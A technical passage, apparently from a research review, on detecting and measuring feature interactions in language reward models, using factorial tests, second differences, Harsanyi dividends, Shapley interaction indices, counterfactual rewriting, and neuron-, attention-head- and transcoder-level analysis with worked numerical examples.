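In the agreement example, a constant of 1.0 (the reward for disagreeing with a user who is wrong) and three latents reproduce all four rewards exactly:

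| Latent, active only when the response | Contribution |
|---|---|
| agrees with a user who is wrong | −0.6 |
| disagrees with a user who is right | −0.8 |
| agrees with a user who is right | +1.0 |

The sum is perfectly linear, yet the second difference is still 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. Someone who read the three contributions as separate feature values would miss it. To find it, a researcher can measure the activations in all four cases. Writing z_i(A, B) for the activation of latent i, the second difference of the reward is

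Σ_i (w_r · d_i) [z_i(1,1) − z_i(1,0) − z_i(0,1) + z_i(0,0)] + w_r · (ε₁₁ − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁ + ε₀₀)

The error term belongs in this formula too, because the part of the state that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct may be the part specific to the combination.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since an autoencoder can create a latent for a combination that has no value of its own. Suppose feature A moves the state by one unit along u, and feature B moves it by one unit along v, at right angles to u. Together they move it by u + v. Two latents would need activations that add up to 2, but a single latent in the direction (u + v)/√2 needs only 1.41. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the combined latent if the two features often occur together.

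Suppose A is worth 0.6 and B 1.2, with nothing extra for having both. When both are on, the combined latent contributes 1.8 and the separate latents for A and B contribute nothing. The second difference is 1.8 for the combined latent, −0.6 for A's latent and −1.2 for B's, so the total is zero. A large contribution from a latent labelled "A and B" therefore does not prove conjunctive value. Only the total second difference over all latents and the reconstruction error measures that value correctly, and it always equals the second difference of the rewards themselves. The latents can help to find candidate combinations, but they do not show how the network computes them. They are also harder to interpret if a feature is curved or needs several dimensions, because the autoencoder may split it among many directions.

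## Measuring whether a combination has a value of its own

A researcher can test a combination for conjunctive value without looking inside the network. They write responses with and without each feature, then take the second difference of the scores.

### Scoring all four versions of a response

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model values hedging differently in correct and incorrect answers. A factorial test scores every combination of the two features. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the researcher writes a direct and a hedged answer that name Canberra, and a direct and a hedged answer that name Sydney. The scores might be:

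| | Incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Hedged | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Hedging adds 0.2 to the incorrect answer's reward and lowers the correct answer's reward by 0.8, so the second difference is 1.2 − 0.7 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −1.0. Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel because all four answers share the same prompt.

A test that changes one feature at a time from a single starting response can't show whether a combination has a value of its own, because it never scores the version with both changes. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, acknowledges this limit. Its main test changes one factor at a time across 18 conditions, so the study tests for interactions with a separate grid of all 24 combinations of task, perspective, role and sentiment.

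A single prompt is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats the test on many prompts and computes a second difference D for each. The estimate is the mean of D, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of D and n is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, a mean of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to −0.4. The spread of D matters too, because a mean of zero can come from +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half.

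Estimating a second difference takes more data than estimating the value of a single feature. If incidental wording adds independent errors with equal variance to the four scores, the second difference has four times the variance of the average effect of hedging. It therefore takes four times as many prompts to estimate with the same precision. If the second difference is half as large as the hedging effect, detecting it equally reliably takes sixteen times as many prompts.

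Rewordings of the same prompt are not independent samples. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares language models with human survey respondents, drew 200 answers from each model for every scenario and clustered its standard errors by scenario. Similarly, a reward model test with 20 rewordings of each of 100 prompts should cluster its standard errors by prompt. If the rewordings of each prompt all gave nearly the same D, treating all 2,000 results as independent would make the standard error about 4.5 times too small.

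### When a rewrite changes something else

Researchers usually ask a language model to write the different versions, and it often changes more than they asked for. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), producing ideal counterfactual texts is intractable, so such rewrites are only approximations.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They planted typos in the reviews and asked GPT-4o to change whether each review started with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review originally started with a vowel, and its reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest an effect of 2.0, but comparing the two rewrites gives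 the correct effect of zero.

In a factorial test, the same error looks like an interaction. Suppose the original response has neither feature and is left unchanged, while the other three versions are rewrites that each score 2.0 higher because the rewriter also corrected typos. These gains change the second difference by 2.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 = −2.0, even if the values of the two features just add up. To avoid this, the researcher can pass all four versions through the rewriter, including the one with neither feature. This is affordable, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

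The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and do not interact with the other features in the reward. We cannot simply assume the second condition when testing for interactions. For example, if typos weaken the reward for correctness, a test on corrected text gives a valid second difference for clean text but not for the original responses.

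Double rewriting also fails if the rewriter makes an extra change only when it adds both features. If that change were a sentence that raised the reward by 0.5, it would add 0.5 to the second difference. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on superficial features, discards rewrites that are empty, match the original or share too few tokens with it. In some subject areas, it also discards rewrites that change the original's numbers. For a factorial test, the researcher should also compare the four versions with one another, for example by checking that adding feature A lengthens the response by the same amount with and without feature B.

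### Combinations of three or more features

A combination of three features can have a value that no pair of them has. To measure it, let v(T) be the reward when the features in the set T are on and all others are off. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S, a measure from game theory that Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, apply to neural networks, is

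I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of features in S. The sum adds and subtracts the rewards of all subsets, so that only the part specific to the full set remains. For two features it is the second difference. For three it is

I(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none)

As an example, let a be "the answer is correct", b "the answer is complete" and c "the answer cites a source":

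| Features on | Reward | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 0 |
| a and c | 1 | 0 |
| b and c | 1 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 5 | 3 |

The triple has a dividend of 5 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 3, and every pair has a dividend of 0. A citation adds 3 to the reward if the answer is both correct and complete, and nothing otherwise. Testing each pair with the third feature off would find no interaction. The reward for any set of features is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, so for the full set it is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

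The better-known Shapley value gives each feature a single number, the average change in reward when that feature is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching the features on one at a time. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) gives an equivalent formula that divides each dividend equally among the features in its set. In the example, a and b each get 1 + 3/3 = 2, and c gets 0 + 3/3 = 1.

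The Shapley value of c is 1, but adding a citation never changes the reward by 1. It changes the reward by 0 in three of the four possible cases and by 3 in the other. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, with weights that follow from the conditions that define it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out these conditions, which include that the features' values must add up to the total change in reward, here 5, and that features with equal contributions in every context must get equal values. A reward model that simply added 2 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c would have the same Shapley values, so we cannot tell from them whether the citation matters by itself.

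A negative dividend can mean that two features are redundant rather than in conflict. If a response gets a reward of 0 with no warning and 1 with a warning at the start, at the end, or both, the pair of warnings has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy as an OR interaction, unlike an AND interaction, which needs every feature in the set.

Allowing both AND and OR interactions makes the description ambiguous, since one OR interaction can be rewritten as several AND interactions. Chen and colleagues searched twice, from different starting values, for the simplest mixture that explained one language model's output on the same sentence. The 100 strongest interactions in the two results overlapped by only 21%. The dividend formula avoids this problem because it gives only one answer for any set of rewards, but it describes redundancy less directly.

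Large combinations are also harder to measure. A dividend for k features combines 2^k rewards. If the rewards' errors are independent and equal in size, the dividend's error is 2^(k/2) times the error of one reward, or about 2.8 times for three features and 5.7 times for five.

### Shapley interactions and second derivatives

The dividend of a pair measures its interaction when all other features are off. In the example, the second difference for a and b is 0 without a citation and 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 with one. The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over such contexts and gives the pair 1.5. The pairs a–c and b–c also get 1.5, so someone who saw only the pair scores might conclude there were three separate pair interactions.

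Other indices weight the contexts differently. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally. It also gives 1.5 here, but generally differs from the Shapley index when there are four or more features. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs keeps the dividends of the single features and divides the triple's dividend of 3 equally among the three pairs, so each pair gets 1. Its scores add up to the total reward, 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.

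For a feature that varies continuously, such as the strength of a direction in an internal state, a researcher can use derivatives instead of separate versions. The mixed second derivative ∂²r/∂a∂b measures how a small increase in b changes the value of a small increase in a. Its average over all values of a and b between 0 and 1 equals the second difference.

Integrated Hessians needs only points on the straight line between a baseline and the input. It produces a table with one entry for each ordered pair of features and one for each feature by itself, and the entries add up to the change in reward. If r = ab and both features go from 0 to 1, the dividend of the pair is 1. Integrated Hessians assigns 0.25 each to (a, b), (b, a), a alone and b alone, so it attributes only half of the change to the interaction, although neither feature has any effect without the other.

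Derivatives can also miss an interaction entirely. If r = max(0, a + b − 1), the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink where a + b = 1, but the second difference is 1. Researchers need to smooth networks with many such kinks before using derivatives to measure interactions.

Of these measures, dividends are best for finding exactly which combination matters among a few features that each have a natural "off" state. A Shapley interaction index is more useful when the other features vary and no context is the obvious choice. Derivatives can be used to screen thousands of latents or token embeddings without rewriting text, but the line from the baseline to the input may pass through internal states that no text would produce.

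### Estimating interactions from a sample of combinations

Scoring every combination of n features takes 2^n versions of each response, which is 1,024 for 10 features and more than a million for 20. If features interact only in pairs, 20 features need 211 versions: one with no features, 20 with one and 190 with two. To find larger interactions without scoring every combination, researchers assume that most interactions are close to zero.

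Sparse estimators fit a formula with few non-zero interactions to the scores of a random sample of combinations. One example is a regression on products of features, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits a regression model to the sampled scores, calculates the interactions from it and, where appropriate, adjusts them using the regression model's errors. Heidari and colleagues instead fit a tensor network, a compact representation of a very large table of coefficients. On standard tabular datasets, their method was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as an established sampling method, with comparable accuracy.

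Estimates of Shapley values and interactions can be much less accurate than the fitted model they come from. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the fitted model is within ε of the true score for every combination, a Shapley value can be wrong by up to 2ε, a pair interaction by up to 4ε, and an interaction of k features by up to 2^k ε. An error of 0.5 in individual rewards could therefore produce a false pair interaction of 2.0. Larger combinations are also harder to measure because they appear in fewer of the scored versions. If each feature is independently on in half of the sample, three given features are all on in 1 in 8 versions, and six given features in only 1 in 64.

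Some theory supports the assumption that few interactions matter. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem that limits the number of AND interactions stronger than a threshold τ to the order of n^ξ/τ, where ξ is usually about 2. The theorem requires, among other things, that a classifier's average confidence falls steadily as more of the input is hidden. A reward model may not meet this condition, because hiding a false or rude phrase can raise the reward.

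Researchers can test an estimator on a model whose interactions they already know. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) evaluates interaction methods on formal languages, which follow explicit rules. For a reward model, the simplest check is to run the full factorial test on new prompts for the combinations the estimator ranks strongest, for the same reason that selected latents need testing on separate data.

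### Work on language reward models

Searches of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applied factorial tests, dividends, Shapley interactions, integrated Hessians or sparse interaction estimators to a language reward model, although such work may exist elsewhere. The closest is *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which adds measured text features to a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. It rates each feature separately using SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. In the example above, this approach would give ratings of 2, 2 and 1 and miss the triple.

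*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a reward among several candidate answers, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses them to divide credit among nine sources of preference data. Neither paper measures the value of a feature within a response.

Tests of one feature at a time can still hint at interactions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to name behaviours that might explain why one response scored higher than another. The paper tested each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. With the most successful version for the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3, adding the behaviour raised the reward in 65.3% of cases, and removing it lowered the reward in 58.6%. Both changes had the expected effect in 48.4% of cases, so about 27%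 of the behaviours worked in only one direction.

Some of these one-way results may come from conjunctive value, because the two responses provide different contexts for the same behaviour. But the rewriter may also have failed to add or remove the behaviour cleanly. Reber and colleagues note that removing a feature from responses that have it can have a very different effect from adding it to responses that lack it. The two effects would be equal in size if the feature had the same weight everywhere, so a reliable difference between them indicates an interaction. Finding the other feature involved requires a factorial test.

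### Feature coupling in a museum

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions in a reward learned from museum visitors. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of from comparisons. The study trained on 18 of 26 recorded paths through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were a visitor's distance from each of 13 exhibits and the visitor's position in the room.

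The reward at each step is −½d², where d is the distance between the list of features and a learned list of parameters. Rusu and colleagues measured d in Euclidean space or in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with radius. They also tested a linear reward and a neural network. A hyperbolic model predicted the visitors' paths best.

To measure the coupling between two exhibits, they held all other features at their median values and varied the two distances, which they had scaled to run from 0 to 1. They subtracted the best additive approximation to see what remained, and summarised the interaction with the second difference

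R(0.9, 0.9) − R(0.9, 0.1) − R(0.1, 0.9) + R(0.1, 0.1)

They repeated this for all 78 pairs of exhibits and then compared the results with co-attendance, which measures whether visitors who came close to one exhibit also tended to come close to the other. The table includes two of the three hyperbolic models.

| Reward model | Correlation with co-attendance | p-value treating pairs as independent | Corrected p-value |
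|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Euclidean | +0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | +0.21 | 0.071 | 0.084 |
| Hyperbolic, curvature −1 | +0.42 | 0.00013 | 0.0034 |
| Hyperbolic, curvature −4 | +0.52 | 0.0000013 | 0.0026 |

The comparison with the linear and Euclidean rewards doesn't support Rusu and colleagues' conclusion that the hyperbolic reward captures genuine interactions in visitors' behaviour, because those two formulas cannot contain interactions. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum of terms with one feature each, so every second difference is exactly zero, and the small correlations in the first two rows presumably reflect rounding errors. The informative comparison is with the neural network, which could have learned interactions but had a weaker correlation than the hyperbolic reward.

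The hyperbolic formula has the opposite limitation, because it produces interactions whether or not the visitors' behaviour contains any. All 78 couplings come from 15 fitted parameters, so the model cannot adjust one pair without affecting others. This may explain why the eight strongest pairs all included exhibit 3 or exhibit 12. The co-attendance figures seem to come mostly from the same visits used to train the model, so they are not independent confirmation.

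The study's other benchmark, a simulated grid with a known reward, would have allowed a better test. An agent gets +1 near both of two kinds of object, −1 near only the first kind and 0 elsewhere, so the true second difference is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2. Rusu and colleagues used this grid to compare how well agents performed with each learned reward, but they measured couplings only in the museum.

They corrected for overlap between the pairs, which are not independent because each exhibit appears in 12 of the 78. They shuffled the exhibit labels 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a correlation as strong as the real one. For the model with curvature −4, this raised the p-value about 2,000-fold. A study that compared the interactions of 13 response features with human judgements would need the same correction.

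### Equivalent rewards with different interactions

Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour even though only one of them contains an interaction. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, study this for agents that receive a reward at every step. Take any function Φ of the agent's situation and define

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

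where s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and γ the discount on future rewards. This change is called potential shaping. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting situation, which the agent cannot influence. The ranking of strategies therefore stays the same.

In one of Jenner and Gleave's examples, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid gets a reward of 1 at a single goal square. Adding a shaping term based on distance or random numbers makes the reward look complicated everywhere. Jenner and Gleave searched for the potential Φ that made the reward as sparse or as smooth as possible and recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from preferences remained noisy after the same search, which suggests that the noise included real errors.

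Shaping can also create an interaction. Suppose the reward for moving to a situation with features A and B is A + B, so the combination has no value of its own. With Φ = 2AB and γ = 0.9, moving there from a situation with neither feature earns A + B + 1.8AB. The second difference becomes 1.8, but the agent should behave as before. An interaction in a step-by-step reward therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent versions the training produced. Rusu and colleagues rule out most shaped versions by making the reward depend only on the visitor's current situation, so their couplings also depend on this restriction.

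This problem is easier to avoid with language reward models because they usually score a complete response. The prompt serves as the starting situation, so if all four versions answer the same prompt, the second difference is the same for every equivalent reward.

Jenner and Gleave point out that some applications allow a broader definition of equivalence. If a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several answers, any increasing function of the reward gives the same choices. Like the earlier conversion of rewards to probabilities, such a function can change the second difference, so its size is meaningless in this application. But if a feature raises the reward in one context and lowers it in another, every increasing function preserves that reversal. In the hedging example, the model would still prefer the direct version of the correct answer and the hedged version of the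 incorrect one.

### Deciding when a feature is absent

The baseline affects the value of a combination as well as that of a single feature. In the citation example, the dividend of "correct and complete" changes from 0 to 3 if citations are standard and the baseline answer includes one.

A text feature rarely has an obvious "off" state. A polite response could be compared with a neutral one or a rude one, and the effects of politeness and correctness on the reward might be additive in the first comparison but not in the second. Deleting the polite words instead can leave broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. Ren and colleagues hide parts of the input by replacing them with fixed baseline values, and note that swapping the hidden and visible states turns OR interactions into AND interactions.

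A researcher can average over the values a feature takes in a dataset instead of fixing one baseline. Heidari and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The observational definition averages only over responses that share the features under study, which keeps the dataset's correlations between features. The interventional definition holds those features fixed and draws the rest from the whole dataset, which breaks the correlations.

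The two can disagree about whether an interaction exists. Suppose that half of all responses are long and detailed, the other half are short and vague, and the reward is 1 for detail regardless of length. For a long, detailed response, the average rewards are:

| Features held fixed | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detail | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
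| Second difference | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the observational definition, length appears to have value because long responses in this dataset are always detailed, and the two features appear to interact because they carry the same information. Supporters argue that the interventional definition relies on unrealistic combinations, such as long, vague responses. Critics reply that the observational definition assigns value to features that the model doesn't use.

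The interventional definition is better for finding out what a reward model values, because it measures how the reward responds to each feature. The objection about unrealistic text still applies, so the researcher should check that the rewritten responses are plausible. Publishing the average reward for every combination, not just the final interaction score, would let readers recalculate the result with any tested version as the baseline.

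## Locating the components that compute a combination

A factorial test can show that a reward model adds 2.4 when the response agrees and the user is right, but it can't show which part of the network below the linear head computes that amount. MLP neurons and attention heads can both produce it, and the second difference of each component's output indicates which components to examine.

### How an MLP neuron detects a combination

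An MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, applies a non-linear function, and writes the result back along a fixed direction. The simplest common choice is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose that a neuron reads A, "the response agrees with the user", and B, "the user is right", each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its activation is ReLU(A + B − 1):

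| | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | −1 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is active only when both features are present. If its output adds 2.4 to the reward per unit of activation, and other components add −0.6 for A and −0.8 for B, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.6A − 0.8B + 2.4 ReLU(A + B − 1)

This formula gives 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 2.0, the four rewards in the agreement example.

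The bias determines how much of the combination the neuron captures. With a bias of 0, the activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the neuron adds the features and the second difference is zero. With a bias of −0.5, they are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The neuron still responds to either feature alone, but the second difference is now 0.5. A neuron that looks like an "agreement" detector may therefore produce part of a conjunctive value.

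A different neuron can produce the same four rewards. ReLU(A − B) is active only when the response agrees with a user who is wrong, and the formula

r = 1 + 1.8A − 0.8B − 2.4 ReLU(A − B)

also gives 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 2.0. The original network adds a bonus for agreeing with a user who is right, while this one subtracts a penalty for agreeing with a user who is wrong. The four rewards cannot distinguish these mechanisms, but the neurons' activations can. The difference also matters for partial features. If A and B are both 0.5, the reward is 0.3 with the bonus and 1.5 with the penalty.

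Llama models use gated MLPs, which *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes as prevalent in competitive models. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth non-linear function, and multiplies the results. The neuron can detect a combination of A and B if one sum responds to A and the other to B.

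### How an attention head passes on a feature conditionally

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the resulting scores determine each token's weight. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. This multiplication allows a head to combine two features.

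Suppose the value vector of the response token that expresses agreement has a component of 3A along the reward direction. The last token's query contains B, so the head gives the agreement token an attention weight of 0.9 when the user is right and 0.1 when the user is wrong. If the other tokens contribute nothing, the head adds 2.7 when both features are present, 0.3 when only A is present, and 0 when A is absent. Its second difference is 2.7 − 0.3 − 0 + 0 = 2.4.

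The attention score is also a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses this to describe heads with rules, such as "this output feature is active if feature q is present at the current token and feature k at an earlier one". Its rules allow only one feature per token, but the score can depend on many pairs at once, so a head that mainly matches "the user is right" with "the response agrees" may also respond to other pairs.

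### The second difference of each component

The second difference of the reward splits across components in the same way as the reward itself. If c_k(A, B) is the vector that component k adds at the last token in each of the four versions, its share is

D_k = w · [c_k(1,1) − c_k(1,0) − c_k(0,1) + c_k(0,0)] / ρ

Here w includes the normalisation's gain. Using the same value of ρ in all four cases leaves out any effect of the final normalisation.

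Here is a toy network that produces the agreement example. The entries are contributions along w, divided by ρ.

| Component | Neither | A only | B only | Both | D_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| MLP, layer 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| MLP, layer 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP, layer 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
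| Reward | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The layer 30 MLP writes the whole conjunctive value. Ordinary attribution would also assign 2.4 to this MLP in the last case, but would not show that the amount depends on the combination.

The same calculation works for individual neurons, since an MLP's output is the sum of what its neurons write. If neuron j has activation a_j and output direction p_j, then

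D_j = (w · p_j / ρ) [a_j(1,1) − a_j(1,0) − a_j(0,1) + a_j(0,0)]

This would help with Skywork, where the same few late MLPs had the largest attributions for every subject. One of those MLPs could contain separate neurons for several combinations. The researcher should confirm the selected neurons on new prompts, as with selected latents.

Nadaf's library already records every attention and MLP output at the last token, so the block-level calculation needs only four runs and some subtraction. A search of preprints found no published use of this calculation on a reward model.

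Interactions between pairs of components can be measured in a similar way to those between pairs of features. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied ten attention heads in GPT-2 on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. It replaced the outputs of different sets of heads with their averages and measured how well the model still distinguished the names. For all 45 pairs, it separated synergy, where two heads achieve more together than separately, from redundancy. The strongest synergy, 0.383, was between heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name. Three other heads had almost no effect when replaced one at a time, but contributed substantially in pairs.

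Synergy between two heads does not show that either computes a combination of features. If one head only passes on what the other has computed, removing either destroys the effect, so the pair has high synergy. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image classifier's output among paths that pass through attention heads in both, one, or neither of two chosen blocks. This shows where heads act in sequence, but it also does not show whether they compute a combination.

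### Separating the source from later copies

A linear step cannot create a second difference, but it can copy one. If a step multiplies its input x by a matrix M and adds a constant, the second difference of its output is

M (x₁₁ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₀₀)

This is zero if the input has no second difference. If an earlier neuron has created one, the step can pass it on, change its direction or enlarge it.

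Suppose a neuron in the toy network's layer 12 MLP detects the combination and writes it at right angles to w, and the layer 30 MLP only copies this signal onto w. The table then shows zero for layer 12, where the combination was computed, and 2.4 for layer 30. Without the projection onto w, the second difference of the layer 12 output would be nonzero. But almost any non-linear block changes some direction in response to some combination, so an early second difference may be unrelated to the reward.

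An intervention, a form of patching, can connect the two blocks. The researcher runs the version with both features but replaces the layer 12 output with its additive prediction:

c(1,0) + c(0,1) − c(0,0)

Later layers then recompute their outputs. In the toy network, the reward falls from 2.0 to −0.4, the value it would have if the two effects added up. Replacing the layer 30 output in the same way also lowers the reward to −0.4, so the fall in reward doesn't show which layer computes the combination. The useful measurement is the second difference at layer 30 after the replacement at layer 12. If that difference disappears, layer 30 was only passing on the signal from layer 12. The reverse test is unnecessary, because a change at layer 30 cannot affect layer 12.

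A component may also copy part of a second difference from its input and create the rest. For example, suppose a neuron has activation ReLU(z − 1), and its input z is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Its activation is 2 with both features and 0 otherwise, so its second difference is 2. The input already has a second difference of 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. Replacing the 3 with its additive prediction, 2, lowers the activation with both features to 1. The neuron therefore creates a second difference of 1 even when its input is additive, and the other 1 depends on the second difference in its input.

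The four texts often have different lengths, so their tokens do not line up. Researchers can always compare the last token, but replacing outputs at earlier tokens requires texts of equal length or a rule for matching positions. Nadaf's patching tool replaces an output with one from another response or with zeros, so a researcher would have to add the option of replacing it with the additive prediction.

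Once a neuron looks like the source, a researcher can look for the components that supply its inputs. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) scores each attention head by the inner product of its output and the neuron's input weights, which measures how strongly the head activates the neuron. It selects the heads whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a factorial test, a researcher could compute these scores for all four versions to find which heads supply A and which supply B. If the effects of A and B are additive in every input but not in the activation, the neuron itself creates the combination.

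### Methods that break up the non-linear layers

The component-level test starts with a combination the researcher has already chosen. Other methods divide the non-linear computation into smaller parts, which could reveal combinations nobody thought to test. These methods were designed for models that generate text or classify images, and none of the studies described below applied them to a reward model.

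| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear decomposition | The weights of a bilinear MLP and an output direction | A matrix of interactions between pairs of inputs, and its eigenvectors | 335 million parameters |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | A model, its trained transcoders and one text | A graph of the features that lead to an output | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed |
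| Parameter decomposition | A model's weights and a large body of text | Simple weight components and the tokens where each one matters | 67 million parameters as a whole, or one matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model |

### Interaction matrices in bilinear layers

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the smooth non-linear function. Each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the input x. For any output direction, the layer's contribution can then be written exactly as

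xᵀQx = Σ_ij Q_ij x_i x_j

The matrix Q comes directly from the weights and has one entry for each pair of inputs. It can always be made symmetric, because only the sum of Q_ij and Q_ji affects the result. In a reward model with a bilinear MLP in its last layer, w would be the natural output direction. If feature A moves the layer's input by p and feature B moves it by q, the second difference of the contribution is

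2 pᵀQq

The rest of the input cancels, so the layer contributes the same conjunctive value for every prompt as long as p, q and the normalisation scale don't change. Researchers could read this value from the weights without running the four versions.

Pearce and colleagues simplify Q by splitting it into eigenvectors v_i with eigenvalues λ_i:

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

Suppose two features have directions p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), and a matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and 1.2 in the other two entries. The eigenvectors of Q are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.2, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1.2. Either feature alone produces +0.6 through the first eigenvector and −0.6 through the second, which sum to zero. When both features are present, the first term is 2.4 and the second is zero, so the result is 2.4.

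They found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature raises the probability of positive words such as "good" only when a negation such as "not" occurs with a feature that would otherwise favour negative words. Its interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

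These two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when counting only cases where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested many other features in models with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors predicted the activation with a correlation above 0.75, again counting only cases where the feature was active.

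The sparse autoencoder that defines the output features affects how simple the interactions appear. For one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Failing to find a simple interaction could therefore mean that the autoencoder needs more training.

Existing Llama-based reward models are not bilinear, so this method does not apply to them directly. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the smooth function from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. They did not decompose the converted model, so their suggestion that weight-based analysis is viable for large language models goes beyond what they tested. Anyone converting a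 reward model would also need to check that its rewards and second differences had stayed the same.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder replaces an MLP block with sparsely active latents. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that, unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the output.

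An attribution graph uses transcoders to trace how a model reached an output on one text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces every MLP with its transcoder, adds an error term for whatever the transcoder misses, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values for that text. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that text.

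With these parts frozen, the influence of one active latent on another is linear. To get the strength of a connection, pass the source latent's decoder direction through the frozen layers, take the dot product of the result with the target latent's encoder direction, and multiply by the source's activation. In a reward model, the final node could be the reward, with w in place of an encoder direction.

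A graph for a single text can easily hide a conjunctive value. If a latent computes ReLU(A + B − 1) and both features are present, the graph shows a contribution of 1 from each. A latent that just adds the features, ReLU(A + B), has the same two connections. The two latents differ only in their bias, and the difference becomes clear when one feature is absent.

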